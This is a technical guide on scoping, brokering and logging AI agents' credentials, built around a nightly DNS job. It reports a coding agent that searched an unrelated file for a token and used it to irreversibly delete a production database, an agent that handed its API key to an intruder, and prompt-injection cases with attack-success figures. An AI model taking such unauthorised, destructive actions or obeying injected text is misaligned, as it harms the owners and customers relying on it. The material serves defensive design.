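A broker keeps an agent from copying a credential, but the credential still permits everything it did before. Even by Corvic's own ratings, its vault did little about connectors with too many permissions. The owner has to narrow those permissions.

It helps to write a scope as a set of pairs, each with an operation and a resource, as Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) do in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Updating the record for `preview.example.com` is one pair, and deleting that record is another. The resource may belong to an environment, which is a separate copy of a system, such as production for customers or staging for tests. Other limits can apply to every pair at once: the audience that accepts the credential, the time it expires and the amount it can spend. A spending limit belongs to the scope only if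 the service refuses calls beyond it, since an alert alone doesn't stop the spending.

Excess permission is what the credential grants beyond what the job needs. If G is the set of granted pairs and N the set of needed pairs, the excess is G \ N, the pairs in G that aren't in N. The opposite difference, N \ G, also matters because each pair in it will cause a call to fail during an unattended run.

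### Counting the excess

Suppose the nightly job's owner moves the project to a hosting platform that offers 40 operations, and the account there contains 15 project environments. That makes 600 pairs of operation and environment. The DNS task needs two of them, reading and updating the domain settings of the preview environment.

| What the token permits | Pairs granted | Excess pairs |
|---|---|---|
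| Every operation in every environment | 600 | 598 |
| Every operation in the preview environment | 40 | 38 |
| The two domain operations in every environment | 30 | 28 |
| The two domain operations in the preview environment | 2 | 0 |

Limiting the token to one environment removes about 94% of the excess, but the remaining 38 pairs include deleting that environment's database. Limiting only the operations leaves 28 excess pairs, which at worst let an agent break the other domains. The number of excess pairs is therefore a poor measure of the danger, and an owner should also check what each pair allows.

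Real tokens are much like the invented ones. Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent that reaches GitHub through an MCP server with one of GitHub's older tokens. The agent can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. It needs only two read-only tools to summarize one repository's open issues. Excess permissions are not limited to agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and another that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows.

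Working out which permissions a job needs is harder than listing the ones its token grants. *Aletheia* (2026) uses experiments to check the permissions requested for a coding agent in a repository's rules. It runs the same task with and without a permission, and flags the permission if the project's tests still pass without it. The nightly job's owner could do this by hand with a second GitHub token that lacks workflow access. One successful night would be weak evidence that the job doesn't need that access, though, because the agent may take different steps the next time.

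### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, mentions no attacker and no injected instruction. It gives this sequence:

1. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment when it met a credential mismatch.
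2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains.
4. It sent Railway a single web request with the token, and Railway deleted the volume. This took nine seconds.

The volume held production data. Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

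When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such text afterwards. The agent also listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive Git commands. Crane reasonably concludes that instructions in a prompt are advice and that something outside the model has to enforce them.

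Crane blames Railway's tokens most of all. He writes that nothing warned him that a token made for domain changes had authority over Railway's entire API. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", with no limits by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had account scope, the broadest Railway offers. A narrower scope existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

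Railway's and Crane's accounts agree that the warning was missing but conflict over whether Railway had narrower tokens at all. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token, a workspace token and a project token. It supports Railway's account on environments, since the project token covers only one environment of one project. It also supports Crane's account on operations, because none of the three tokens limits which operations can be performed.

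The narrowest of these tokens might not have protected the database. A project token for staging should not have worked on a production volume, but Crane wanted the token for custom domains, the addresses at which customers reach a service, and those usually belong to production. A project token for production would have been valid in the environment that the agent damaged. Railway's documentation doesn't state whether such a token can delete a volume.

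Railway also offers OAuth tokens, which expire after an hour and come in viewer, member and admin levels for the projects that a user selects. These levels come closer to limiting operations, though each still bundles several permissions, and a person has to approve the grant in a browser. In its guide for agents, Railway now advises choosing "the narrowest token that does the job". The API returns HTTP 200, the success code, for a forbidden request and puts the refusal in the body, so a script that tests a narrow token by checking only the code will record the refusal as a success.

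### A 48-hour delay

Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site and that PocketOS has all its data back. Crane published his account before the recovery, so heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, which relies on it, describes PocketOS as still working from the three-month-old backup.

The lasting change was to deletion. Railway already waited 48 hours before removing the data from a volume deleted in its dashboard, but deletion through the API was immediate. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May that the API now waits too. Railway had known about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer removed the wrong production volume with the same API call. An employee replied in the customer's thread, antjanlaban's *Postgres volume lost*, that the loss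 was permanent and that the documentation warned of it.

Delaying deletion reduces the harm from excess permissions without narrowing them, so it protects owners who chose the wrong token, but only if somebody notices in time. A volume that an agent deletes at 2 a.m. on Saturday is permanently deleted at 2 a.m. on Monday, before most offices open. Railway emails a restoration link when it queues a deletion, so the account's email address should be one that somebody checks at weekends.

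The delay before deletion also confuses people, and could confuse agents. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported a fault because Railway's success message didn't mention the 48-hour delay. The volume still appeared in the list, so meirelon kept trying to delete it. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a volume queued for deletion that still counted towards a customer's storage limit and blocked its replacement. An agent that met that error at night might look for something else to delete.

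Many actions can't wait two days, such as updating a preview address that a maintainer needs now. Nobody can recall an email or a published secret. For DNS, the script can save the old value before writing the new one, so that it can be restored.

### Asking for more scope during a run

An agent can also start with a small scope and request more when a call fails. Suppose its token for an MCP server permits only reading DNS records, and it tries to change one. The server replies:

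```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="dns:write"
```

The client then asks the authorization server for a new token and repeats the call. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, the MCP server's reply should name every scope the operation needs, and the client should request those scopes along with the ones it requested before. The new token replaces the old one, so a client that asked only for `dns:write` would lose the ability to read.

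WunderGraph, a company that makes software for connecting APIs, found out what happens without the union. Soormally, in *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, describes a test with MCP's own TypeScript library and a server with separate scopes for reading and changing employee data:

1. The client held `employees:read` and tried to make a change.
2. The server refused and asked for `employees:write`.
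3. The library replaced the old scope with the new one, so the next token could write but not read.
4. The next request needed `employees:read`, the server refused again, and the library dropped `employees:write`.

The browser kept opening for a new login indefinitely. Under MCP's earlier text, servers were expected to repeat the scopes a client already held. Soormally argued that the client should merge the scopes instead, because a server can determine what an operation requires but only the client has a record of what it has collected. The July revision takes the same approach and instructs clients to limit their retries.

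The union has a cost, because the client never gives a scope back. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure this by counting the excess at every step of a run and adding it up:

total excess = |G₁ \ N₁| + |G₂ \ N₂| + … + |Gₜ \ Nₜ|

Here Gₜ is what the agent can do at step t, Nₜ is what that step needs, and the bars mean "the number of permissions in". Take a job that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, with one permission for each:

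| When the agent gets permissions | Excess at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Each for its own step only | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

MCP's union follows the middle row. In twelve invented workflows, Yu and colleagues found average totals of 26, 13 and 0 for the same three methods. They also had a small model, Qwen2 7B, run a mail task with an injected instruction to send a second message. The agent sent it in all nine runs where it kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission expired after use. The formula is more useful than these results, which are to be expected from the definitions. The zero also depended on the researchers telling the system in advance what each step needed.

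### When nobody can consent

In Soormally's test, a person could at least see the browser opening. The nightly job runs unattended, so it needs another way to handle missing permissions. MCP lets a client that acts on its own behalf either request the extra scope or abandon the operation.

Giving up is the safest response when the agent's token lacks a permission it needs, but the job may already have opened a pull request whose preview doesn't work. The owner can avoid half-finished runs by checking the token's scopes before the agent starts.

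The owner can also grant the extra scope in advance. Under the client credentials grant, the authorization server can issue a wider token to any agent whose registration allows it, so the agent's real scope is every permission its registration allows. Starting with a narrow token still limits what a thief can do with a stolen copy, but it gives no protection against an injected instruction, because the agent can request the wider token itself.

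Parkinson and colleagues propose a way to limit such requests. The agent has a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more for a fixed time, within limits the owner sets. Each loan draws on a budget that refills slowly. Powerful permissions use more of the budget, and so does any loan that brings the session closer to breaking Meta's Rule of Two. A loan uses 1.5 times the base amount if the session has one of the rule's three properties and 3 times if it has two. The agent can't borrow a permission that would add the third, however much budget it has left. The system keeps counting a property after the agent returns the permission, because whatever the agent read is still in its context. This last idea is sound, but nobody has tested the scheme, and the amounts are guesses.

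The remaining option is to queue the request for a person to approve. A pull request already works this way. The DNS change could be queued too, since the maintainer who wants the preview is also the person who would approve it in the morning. The request should name the exact change, because somebody who approves `dns:write` approves every change to every record. As with other approvals, the weakness is that people tend to approve most of what they are asked to. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

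Some coding agents instead use another model to decide whether to allow an action. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. Given users' ordinary requests, the checkers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that fell outside those requests. When the researchers added explicit rules about what the user had authorized and ran the tasks again, none of the agents proposed an action outside the request. An owner who relies on a checker overnight should therefore write the rules down. Many of them could then go into the token, where enforcing them doesn't depend on a model.

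### Tokens that the holder can narrow

Most tokens keep the scope they were issued with. A macaroon, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets whoever holds it add restrictions without contacting the service. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short signature and that nobody can practically run backwards:

```
s0 = HMAC(service's secret key, token ID)
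s1 = HMAC(s0, "environment = preview")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = domain.update")
```

The token consists of the ID, the two restrictions and the last signature, `s2`. The holder can add a restriction, such as an expiry at 3 a.m., by using `s2` as the key for the next line and then discarding `s2`. Removing a restriction would require `s1`, which can't be computed from `s2`. The service has the secret key, so it can recompute the chain and then check each restriction against the request.

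The script that starts the nightly job could keep a broad macaroon and give the agent a copy that works only for tonight's DNS change. The agent could narrow that copy further before handing part of the task to a sub-agent. This doesn't help if the agent can read the script's broad original. The service also has to support macaroons and understand every restriction. A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who obtains it can use it within its restrictions.

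*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar rule without special tokens. Its system, CapScope, sets a limit on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any repository text. When an agent delegates work, it proposes how much authority the sub-agent should get, which must fall within that limit.

### Deriving permissions from the task

Few owners will write a careful list of permissions for every task, so researchers have tried to produce the list automatically. Two of the more developed systems are MiniScope, which chooses among the scopes a service already offers, and Progent, which writes rules for individual tool calls.

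Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from each service's public list of which scopes permit which API methods. One scope ranks below another if the other permits all the same methods and more. The agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver picks the cheapest set of scopes that covers them:

minimize the sum of cost(v) × x(v) over all scopes v

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver picks scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and at least one picked scope must permit each planned call. A scope's weight is the number of methods it permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more methods than necessary, because one scope that covers two calls may permit fewer methods than their two narrowest scopes combined. MiniScope then asks the user to approve anything new. It checks each call as it happens and, like a broker, attaches the real credential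 itself.

Zhu and colleagues compared MiniScope with asking a language model to pick the scopes, using invented requests for ten real applications. On average, GPT-5's choices permitted 1.03 to 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, depending on the kind of request, and Qwen 3's permitted up to 2.19 times as many. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. The researchers also found six ready-made connectors that requested more permissions than their tools used. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 methods, although 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it change and delete email, even though it was advertised as read-only.

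Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, built tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's business services, had at least two minimal grants, neither of which contained the other. For Google the figure was 3.2%. One Google task, reading the details of a database project, has two such grants. The first permits 286 methods, including writing to the database. The second is Google's read-only option, but it permits 565 methods across more services. MiniScope's way of counting favours the first. For an agent that reads strangers' text, the second is probably safer unless the additional services hold private data.

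Progent avoids part of this problem because its rules can be narrower than any scope the service sells. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, check the name and the arguments of every tool call. In simplified form, the nightly job's rule might be:

```
allow update_record
  when name == "preview.example.com"
   and address == "203.0.113.10"
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything untrusted, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Progent applies a change automatically if a solver finds that the new rules allow nothing the old ones didn't. Any other change needs approval.

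Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email lists. At first, the agent only has permission to search for that email. The email asks it to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so its permissions must expand to include reading mail and posting to Slack. One of those recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox, which would also require an expansion. The solver detects both expansions but can't determine which one the user would want.

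On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Progent cut the rate of successful attacks on a GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still finished its legitimate tasks about as often. But in that test Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The result is therefore evidence that the model wrote sensible rules, not that the approval step works. Other settings test that step:

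- When the first rules never changed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.
- When Progent refused every expansion, the rate was slightly below 1.0%.
- When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, it was zero.

Refusing every expansion of permissions suits an unattended job, and the loss may be small, since only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions. On a second test, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools.

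*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them. A more practical gap is that Progent stands between the agent and its tools, so it has to cover all of them. The PocketOS agent sent its own web request with a token it had found, so a rule for a `delete_volume` tool would not have applied.

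### Can anyone know what an agent will need?

The main objection to narrow permissions is that people use agents for tasks whose steps they can't list in advance. The user who wants a summary of GitHub issues today may want a broken build fixed tomorrow, which requires writing code. For the agent with Alice's email, the second step depends on the result of the first. Models can't reliably predict which permissions a task needs either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that in a test called AuthBench, frontier models both withheld necessary permissions and granted unnecessary ones. Wrong refusals block legitimate work, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should count them alongside the attacks stopped.

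*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) replies that companies give employees broad roles because nobody could set new permissions for each thing a person does, but an agent receives its task as text, so software can compute the permissions when it assigns the work. This argument is convincing for the nightly job, whose instructions are the same every night, but much less so for Alice's email, where the task's text mostly refers to other text.

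*Lingering Authority* (2026) takes a middle course. In its example, a coding agent has to carry a change from one file to another. The agent starts without access to the second file, gets access when it reaches that part of the work, and loses it when that part is done. A request for an unrelated file of notes fails. Someone still has to declare beforehand that the agent might need the second file, but that is easier than predicting every step.

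As the objection says, owners can't always work out the exact set of permissions a job needs. But they usually know some that it will never need, so the agent still shouldn't have all 600 pairs. The nightly job, for example, never has to delete a database, whatever the issues contain. At PocketOS, Crane knew exactly what the token was for, but Railway sold no token that permitted only that.

A narrow token also does little good if the agent can reach a broader one. If the nightly job's agent has a token limited to the two pairs it needs, but somebody has left an old account token in its home directory, the agent can use all 600 pairs.

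## What must be logged so that an agent's actions can be traced?

Suppose the maintainer opens `preview.example.com` at eight in the morning and finds a stranger's page. The DNS record points to 198.51.100.66 instead of the project's preview server at 203.0.113.10. The maintainer needs to know what changed the record, what else changed that night and which credential to revoke. Nobody watched the run, so the maintainer has to rely on an action log, which records each action, its result, and the identity and credential used.

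In this version of the nightly job, the agent requests the DNS change itself, and a broker holds the Cloudflare token. A useful log entry has ten fields:

| Field | Entry for the DNS change | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 02:14:07 UTC, 5 December 2026 | Whether the change came before or after the trouble began |
| Run ID (one whole execution of the agent) | `run-1205` | What else the agent did that night |
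| Request ID (one call) | `req-7c41` | Which entry in another log describes the same call |
| Agent identity | `nightly-agent` | Which program made the call |
| Person represented | None | Whose request the agent was carrying out, if anyone's |
| Credential identifier | `dns-token-04` | Which token to revoke |
| Action | Update a record | Whether the agent changed, deleted or only read something |
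| Target | `preview.example.com`, old and new address | What to repair, and what value to restore |
| Result | Success | Whether the change took effect |
| Approval | Rule `preview-dns`, version 3 | Whether a person or a setting allowed it |

The credential identifier is a name for the token, never its value. If a service doesn't name its tokens, the owner can log a hash of the token, a fixed-length fingerprint from which it is impractical to recover a long random token. Logging a hash of a short password isn't safe, because a thief can hash guesses until one matches.

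The approval field needs some care in an unattended job. If it contains only "approved", nobody can later distinguish a maintainer's decision from `--trust-all-tools`.

None of these fields shows why the agent picked that address. To find out, the maintainer needs a record of what the agent read before the call, such as the number of each issue. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) likewise propose tracking the prompts and data sources behind an agent's actions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US standards agency NIST.

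### One change in three logs

Here is the same change in simplified form, as the agent's runtime, the broker and the DNS service might each record it:

```
AGENT'S LOG
02:14:07.31  run=run-1205  request=req-7c41  agent=nightly-agent
             credential=broker-token-19  action=dns.update
             target=preview.example.com  new=198.51.100.66  result=200

BROKER'S LOG
02:14:07.36  run=run-1205  request=req-7c41  caller=nightly-agent
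             credential=dns-token-04  rule=preview-dns-v3  decision=allow
             service_request=8f2a90  result=200

SERVICE'S LOG
02:14:07.42  request=8f2a90  credential=dns-token-04  action=record.update
             target=preview.example.com  old=203.0.113.10
             new=198.51.100.66  source=192.0.2.25
```

The maintainer should start with the service's log, since it shows what happened to the record. The source address in that entry is the broker's, so it doesn't identify the agent. Searching the broker's log for `8f2a90` returns `nightly-agent` and `run-1205`. Searching the agent's log for that run shows everything else the agent did. For example, it might show that the agent opened issue 212, which contains the stranger's instruction, forty seconds before the change.

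The broker's entry also points to a repair. Its rule allowed the call because it checked the record's name but not the address.

If the broker hadn't saved `8f2a90`, the maintainer would have to match the two logs by time. That would work if the broker forwarded one DNS change a night, but not if it forwarded dozens of similar calls a second, particularly if the two machines' clocks disagreed.

### Request IDs and lost replies

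The example has two request IDs because the agent's runtime and the service each generate one. The runtime generates `req-7c41` before it sends the request, so the ID exists even if no reply arrives. The service generates `8f2a90`, which its support staff can search for. Cloudflare and GitHub both return this kind of ID in their response headers, but many programs discard it.

The request ID that the client assigns matters most after a timeout, when the runtime has sent a request and received no response. The log should record the result as "unknown", not "failed", because the service may have acted on the request. If the service accepts and stores these IDs, the owner can use an ID such as `req-7c41` to look up what happened.

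An agent usually retries after a timeout, which is harmless for some actions. Setting a DNS record to the same address twice has the same effect as setting it once, provided that nobody changed it in between. Sending an email twice doesn't. An idempotency key is a label that stops a retry from acting twice:

1. The client makes a random key and sends it with the request.
2. The service sends the email and stores the result under that key.
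3. The reply gets lost, so the client sends the request again with the same key.
4. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without sending another email.

Each attempt at an action should have its own request ID, but all attempts at that action should share an idempotency key, so the log must include both. The service must support idempotency keys and usually stores them only for a limited time.

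Agents can defeat this mechanism by accident. If the tool retries by itself, it can reuse the key. But if it reports the timeout to the model, the model may call the tool again, and a tool that makes a new key for each call will then send a second email. The runtime can prevent this by computing the key from the run ID, the recipient and the text, so that the second call produces the same key unless the model rewords the message. However, this also prevents an agent from deliberately sending the same message twice in one run.

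### Following a call across services

A request ID covers one call, but one call often causes others. The agent calls an MCP server, which calls the broker, which calls the DNS service. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, gives programs a common way to pass an identifier along such a chain, in a header like this:

```
traceparent: 00-7d1f0c5a9b3e4f628a10c4d2e65b9f13-c2a94e7710bd3f58-01
```

`00` is the version. The longest part is the trace ID, which stays the same along the whole chain. The next part is the ID of the calling step, which each program replaces with its own step's ID before passing the header on. The final `01` means the caller may have recorded this trace.

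OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines how programs record traces, has standard names for the steps an AI agent takes, such as `invoke_agent` and `execute_tool`, and for the fields in its records, such as `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.tool.name`. An owner who uses these names can run the same search on records from agents built with different frameworks. Some of the names have changed between versions, so a search that uses the old names can miss new entries.

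An action log is still necessary when a system records traces. Traces are meant mainly for finding slow or faulty programs, and many systems keep only a sample of them to save money. If the owner keeps one trace in a hundred, the one that includes the DNS change will probably be missing. Outside services may also ignore the header, which is another reason to save the request IDs they return.

A trace ID also doesn't prove anything about the caller, because any program can send any value. An agent that follows a hostile instruction could label its calls with another run's ID. A safer design is to issue the agent a new token for each run, with the run ID in the token's signed claims. The broker can then copy the run ID from a token it has checked.

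### Why agents shouldn't share a key

Suppose the owner runs three agents that call the DNS service directly with the same token. The service's log shows `dns-token-04` for all of them. If they run on the same server, they also share a source address, and nobody can tell from that log which agent changed a DNS record. The agents' own logs might identify it, but the agent that made the bad change may have kept the least reliable log. Revoking the token to block that agent also blocks the other two.

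NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, describes this as an accountability gap. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The same objection applies to an agent that runs under its user's account, because the log then can't separate what the person did from what the agent did. (An earlier section compares an agent's own account with one that acts for a person.)

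Even with separate keys, the log identifies only the key, so a thief's calls look like the agent's unless the log also records where each call came from. A hijacked agent is harder to spot because its calls come from the right place. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on government guidance from May 2026, mentions compromised agents that approve payments and copy out sensitive data while their audit log entries look legitimate. The three entries for the DNS change also look legitimate, and only the new address and the record of issue 212 reveal the problem.

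### Where to keep the log

If the `nightly-agent` account can edit its own log, so can anyone who controls the agent. The agent may also delete old logs without any hostile instruction, to make room when it runs out of disk space. The runtime should therefore send each entry to another machine as soon as it is created, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them.

This protects old entries from later edits, but a compromised runtime can still leave out a call or send a false description of it. The broker's and the service's logs are better evidence because the agent can't write to either, and any call that uses the brokered token has to pass through both systems.

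A hash chain makes later edits visible. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

```
h1 = hash(entry1)
h2 = hash(h1 + entry2)
h3 = hash(h2 + entry3)
```

Changing entry 1 changes `h1` and every hash after it. Someone who controls the log machine could recompute the whole chain, so the owner needs to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. The job could email it to the maintainer every morning. The owner can also use the copy to check whether someone has deleted entries from the end of the log.

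The owner also has to decide what the agent may do when it can't reach the log machine. The agent can reasonably keep reading issues, but it shouldn't change the DNS record until it can log the change. The runtime should write one entry before the call and another after it, so that a crash halfway through still leaves a record of the attempt.

### Keeping secrets out

NIST lists logs among the widely accessible places where people leave keys unprotected. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing authorization headers, cookies, secrets in the query part of a URL, and signed URLs, which anyone who has them can use until they expire, from an agent's records. They would keep the connector's identifier, the policy decision and the identifiers that link one log to another.

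A broker can keep the key out of its logs by recording the request before adding the key. But the reply may also contain a secret, for instance when the agent creates a new token. Kenney and colleagues judged that their vault cut the risk of leaks through logs and error messages from 16 to 8 on their 25-point scale, so whoever sets up the logging still needs to guard against them.

Recording only chosen fields is safer than recording everything and deleting what looks like a secret. A filter that searches for familiar token formats will miss an encoded token, as GitHub's scanner did in the Copilot attack. The filter also has to run before the entry is written to disk, or backups may keep the unfiltered version.

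This conflicts with the need to know what the agent read. A full transcript is the best record of that, but it may contain passwords, personal data and an attacker's text. The owner can keep transcripts in a separate store that few people can open, delete them sooner and put only a reference in the action log. The transcripts still contain the instruction in issue 212, so if an investigator asks another agent to read them, that agent could follow it.

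### Asking the agent why

An agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence, as the PocketOS agent's written explanation was. Asking for one is the quickest way to investigate and may produce a useful lead, but the model can give a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected its choice. A new session of the nightly agent wouldn't have the text of the earlier session unless somebody supplied it.

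Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner". Actions can be logged this way because the broker and the service can confirm them. A tamper-proof log of intent can show what reason the agent gave and when, but not whether it was the real reason.

### The METR key theft

METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, had a key stolen in March 2026 and took weeks to notice. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. According to METR (2026), the app was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote most of it, and a flaw silently turned the login off, so anyone could reach the agents for several days.

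METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for words related to language models or agents. The attacker then asked an agent for its model key, and the agent revealed it. They also added an SSH key to the server so they could return. Over the next three weeks, they used the stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of model credits. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so that figure is their commercial value and not METR's loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

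METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

- Its evaluations use huge amounts of text, and its staff were used to odd errors, including rate-limit errors (refusals for sending too many requests) that often didn't reflect heavy use.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show data on rate-limited requests to all users.
- It wasn't paying, so no budget would run out, and it had no way to set a spending limit on a key like this one.

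The first reason is more understandable given how much METR normally uses. METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), about an intrusion covered in the next section, estimates that METR spent roughly $400,000 of free credits on its experiments. The thief used about $28,600 a day on average, which would be absurdly high for the nightly job but evidently wasn't for METR.

METR eventually recognized that the increase wasn't part of any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server. An owner can check for unexplained usage routinely if every agent has its own key and logs every call under a run ID. The owner subtracts the logged usage from the usage the model company reports. Any difference comes from either a logging fault or someone using a stolen key, no matter how high total usage is. This check wouldn't catch an attacker who works through the agent itself, because those calls would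 be in the log.

After finding the server, METR shut it down, kept a copy of its disk and replaced every credential on it. It also revoked the researcher's access and wiped their laptop. METR and its security consultant, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key. Afterwards METR made these changes, among others:

- It added spending alerts to keys where possible, and set up monitoring for unusual key use.
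- It expanded its logging of API use and database queries, and worked to remove alerts that were only noise.
- It tightened its rules against putting METR credentials on machines it doesn't run, and made a security review compulsory before researchers put an app on the public internet.
- It shortened the life of credentials and reduced some of their permissions.

An organization also needs query records to determine whether attackers exploited a bug before it was reported. In a second incident, in May, attackers probed METR's public systems, including a database query service with a bug that could have exposed unpublished results. After an outside researcher reported the bug, METR investigated whether the attackers had already used it and found no indication that they had discovered it or read any private data.

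### Spending limits and alerts

For an unattended job, a spending limit matters more than an alert, because the alert may arrive while everyone is asleep. But a thief who uses up the day's allowance also stops the real job.

Small users have an advantage here because their normal spending is predictable. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* describes a team whose bill went from $180 a month to $82,000 in 48 hours. If the thief spent at a steady rate, a limit of ten times the usual monthly bill would have stopped the calls after about an hour.

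Thieves can spend quickly because they resell what they steal. *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes a Google report from November 2026 on cases in which fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. In one, an attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, or at least 17 a second. A daily check of the bill is too slow to stop this. A nightly job that normally uses $4 of model time could have a limit of $10 a day and an alert at $6. If the job runs on free credits, the owner can set the thresholds in tokens or calls.

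### What rules and guidance ask for

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it does not yet apply. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation.

The EU postponed this duty in July 2026, partly because the technical standards for meeting it were late. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two dates:

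- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that the safety laws listed in Annex I cover, such as medical devices.

The duty generally doesn't apply to systems put on the market before those dates unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The nightly job almost certainly isn't high-risk, though an agent that sorts job applications probably would be.

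Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, and doesn't require a run ID, a credential identifier or most of the other fields in the table above. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the biometric logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft notes on the Act, mistakenly applies nearly the same list to every high-risk system. The notes also cite the Act's rule that organizations using a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months.

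*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors won't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI systems work together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, which these records don't capture. This is a good argument for the fields that record approvals and the person the agent represents, though regulators may read Article 12 less strictly.

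In the United States, NIST is still asking how to link an agent's actions both to the agent's own identity and to the person who authorized them. Booth and colleagues raised the question in a paper that was open for comment from February to April 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk in November, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of the responses but not yet a project description.

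In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC). It tells organizations to establish "ongoing visibility and assurance" over their agents, and to consider whether a less risky tool could do a repetitive job instead.

NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* includes plans for one set of controls for single agents and another for groups of agents. The only draft outline it lists, from January 2026, covers predictive AI.

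## How often do agents leak secrets or use credentials nobody gave them?

An agent can leak a secret by accident or because an attacker induced it to. It can also use a credential it found on its own, even if its owner's secrets never leak. Published figures often count these failures together, although different safeguards prevent them.

| Failure | Example | What helps | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
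| Accidental disclosure | An agent prints its token into a log | Keeping secrets out of the agent's runtime, scanning before publication | Filtering out injected instructions |
| Induced disclosure | METR's agent gave its key to an intruder who asked for it | A broker that ties each key to one host, keeping strangers' text away from the agent | Scanning for familiar token formats, if the agent encodes the secret |
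| Use of a found credential | The PocketOS agent used a token from an unrelated file | Deleting stray credentials, restricting the files and hosts the agent can reach | Narrowing the agent's own token |

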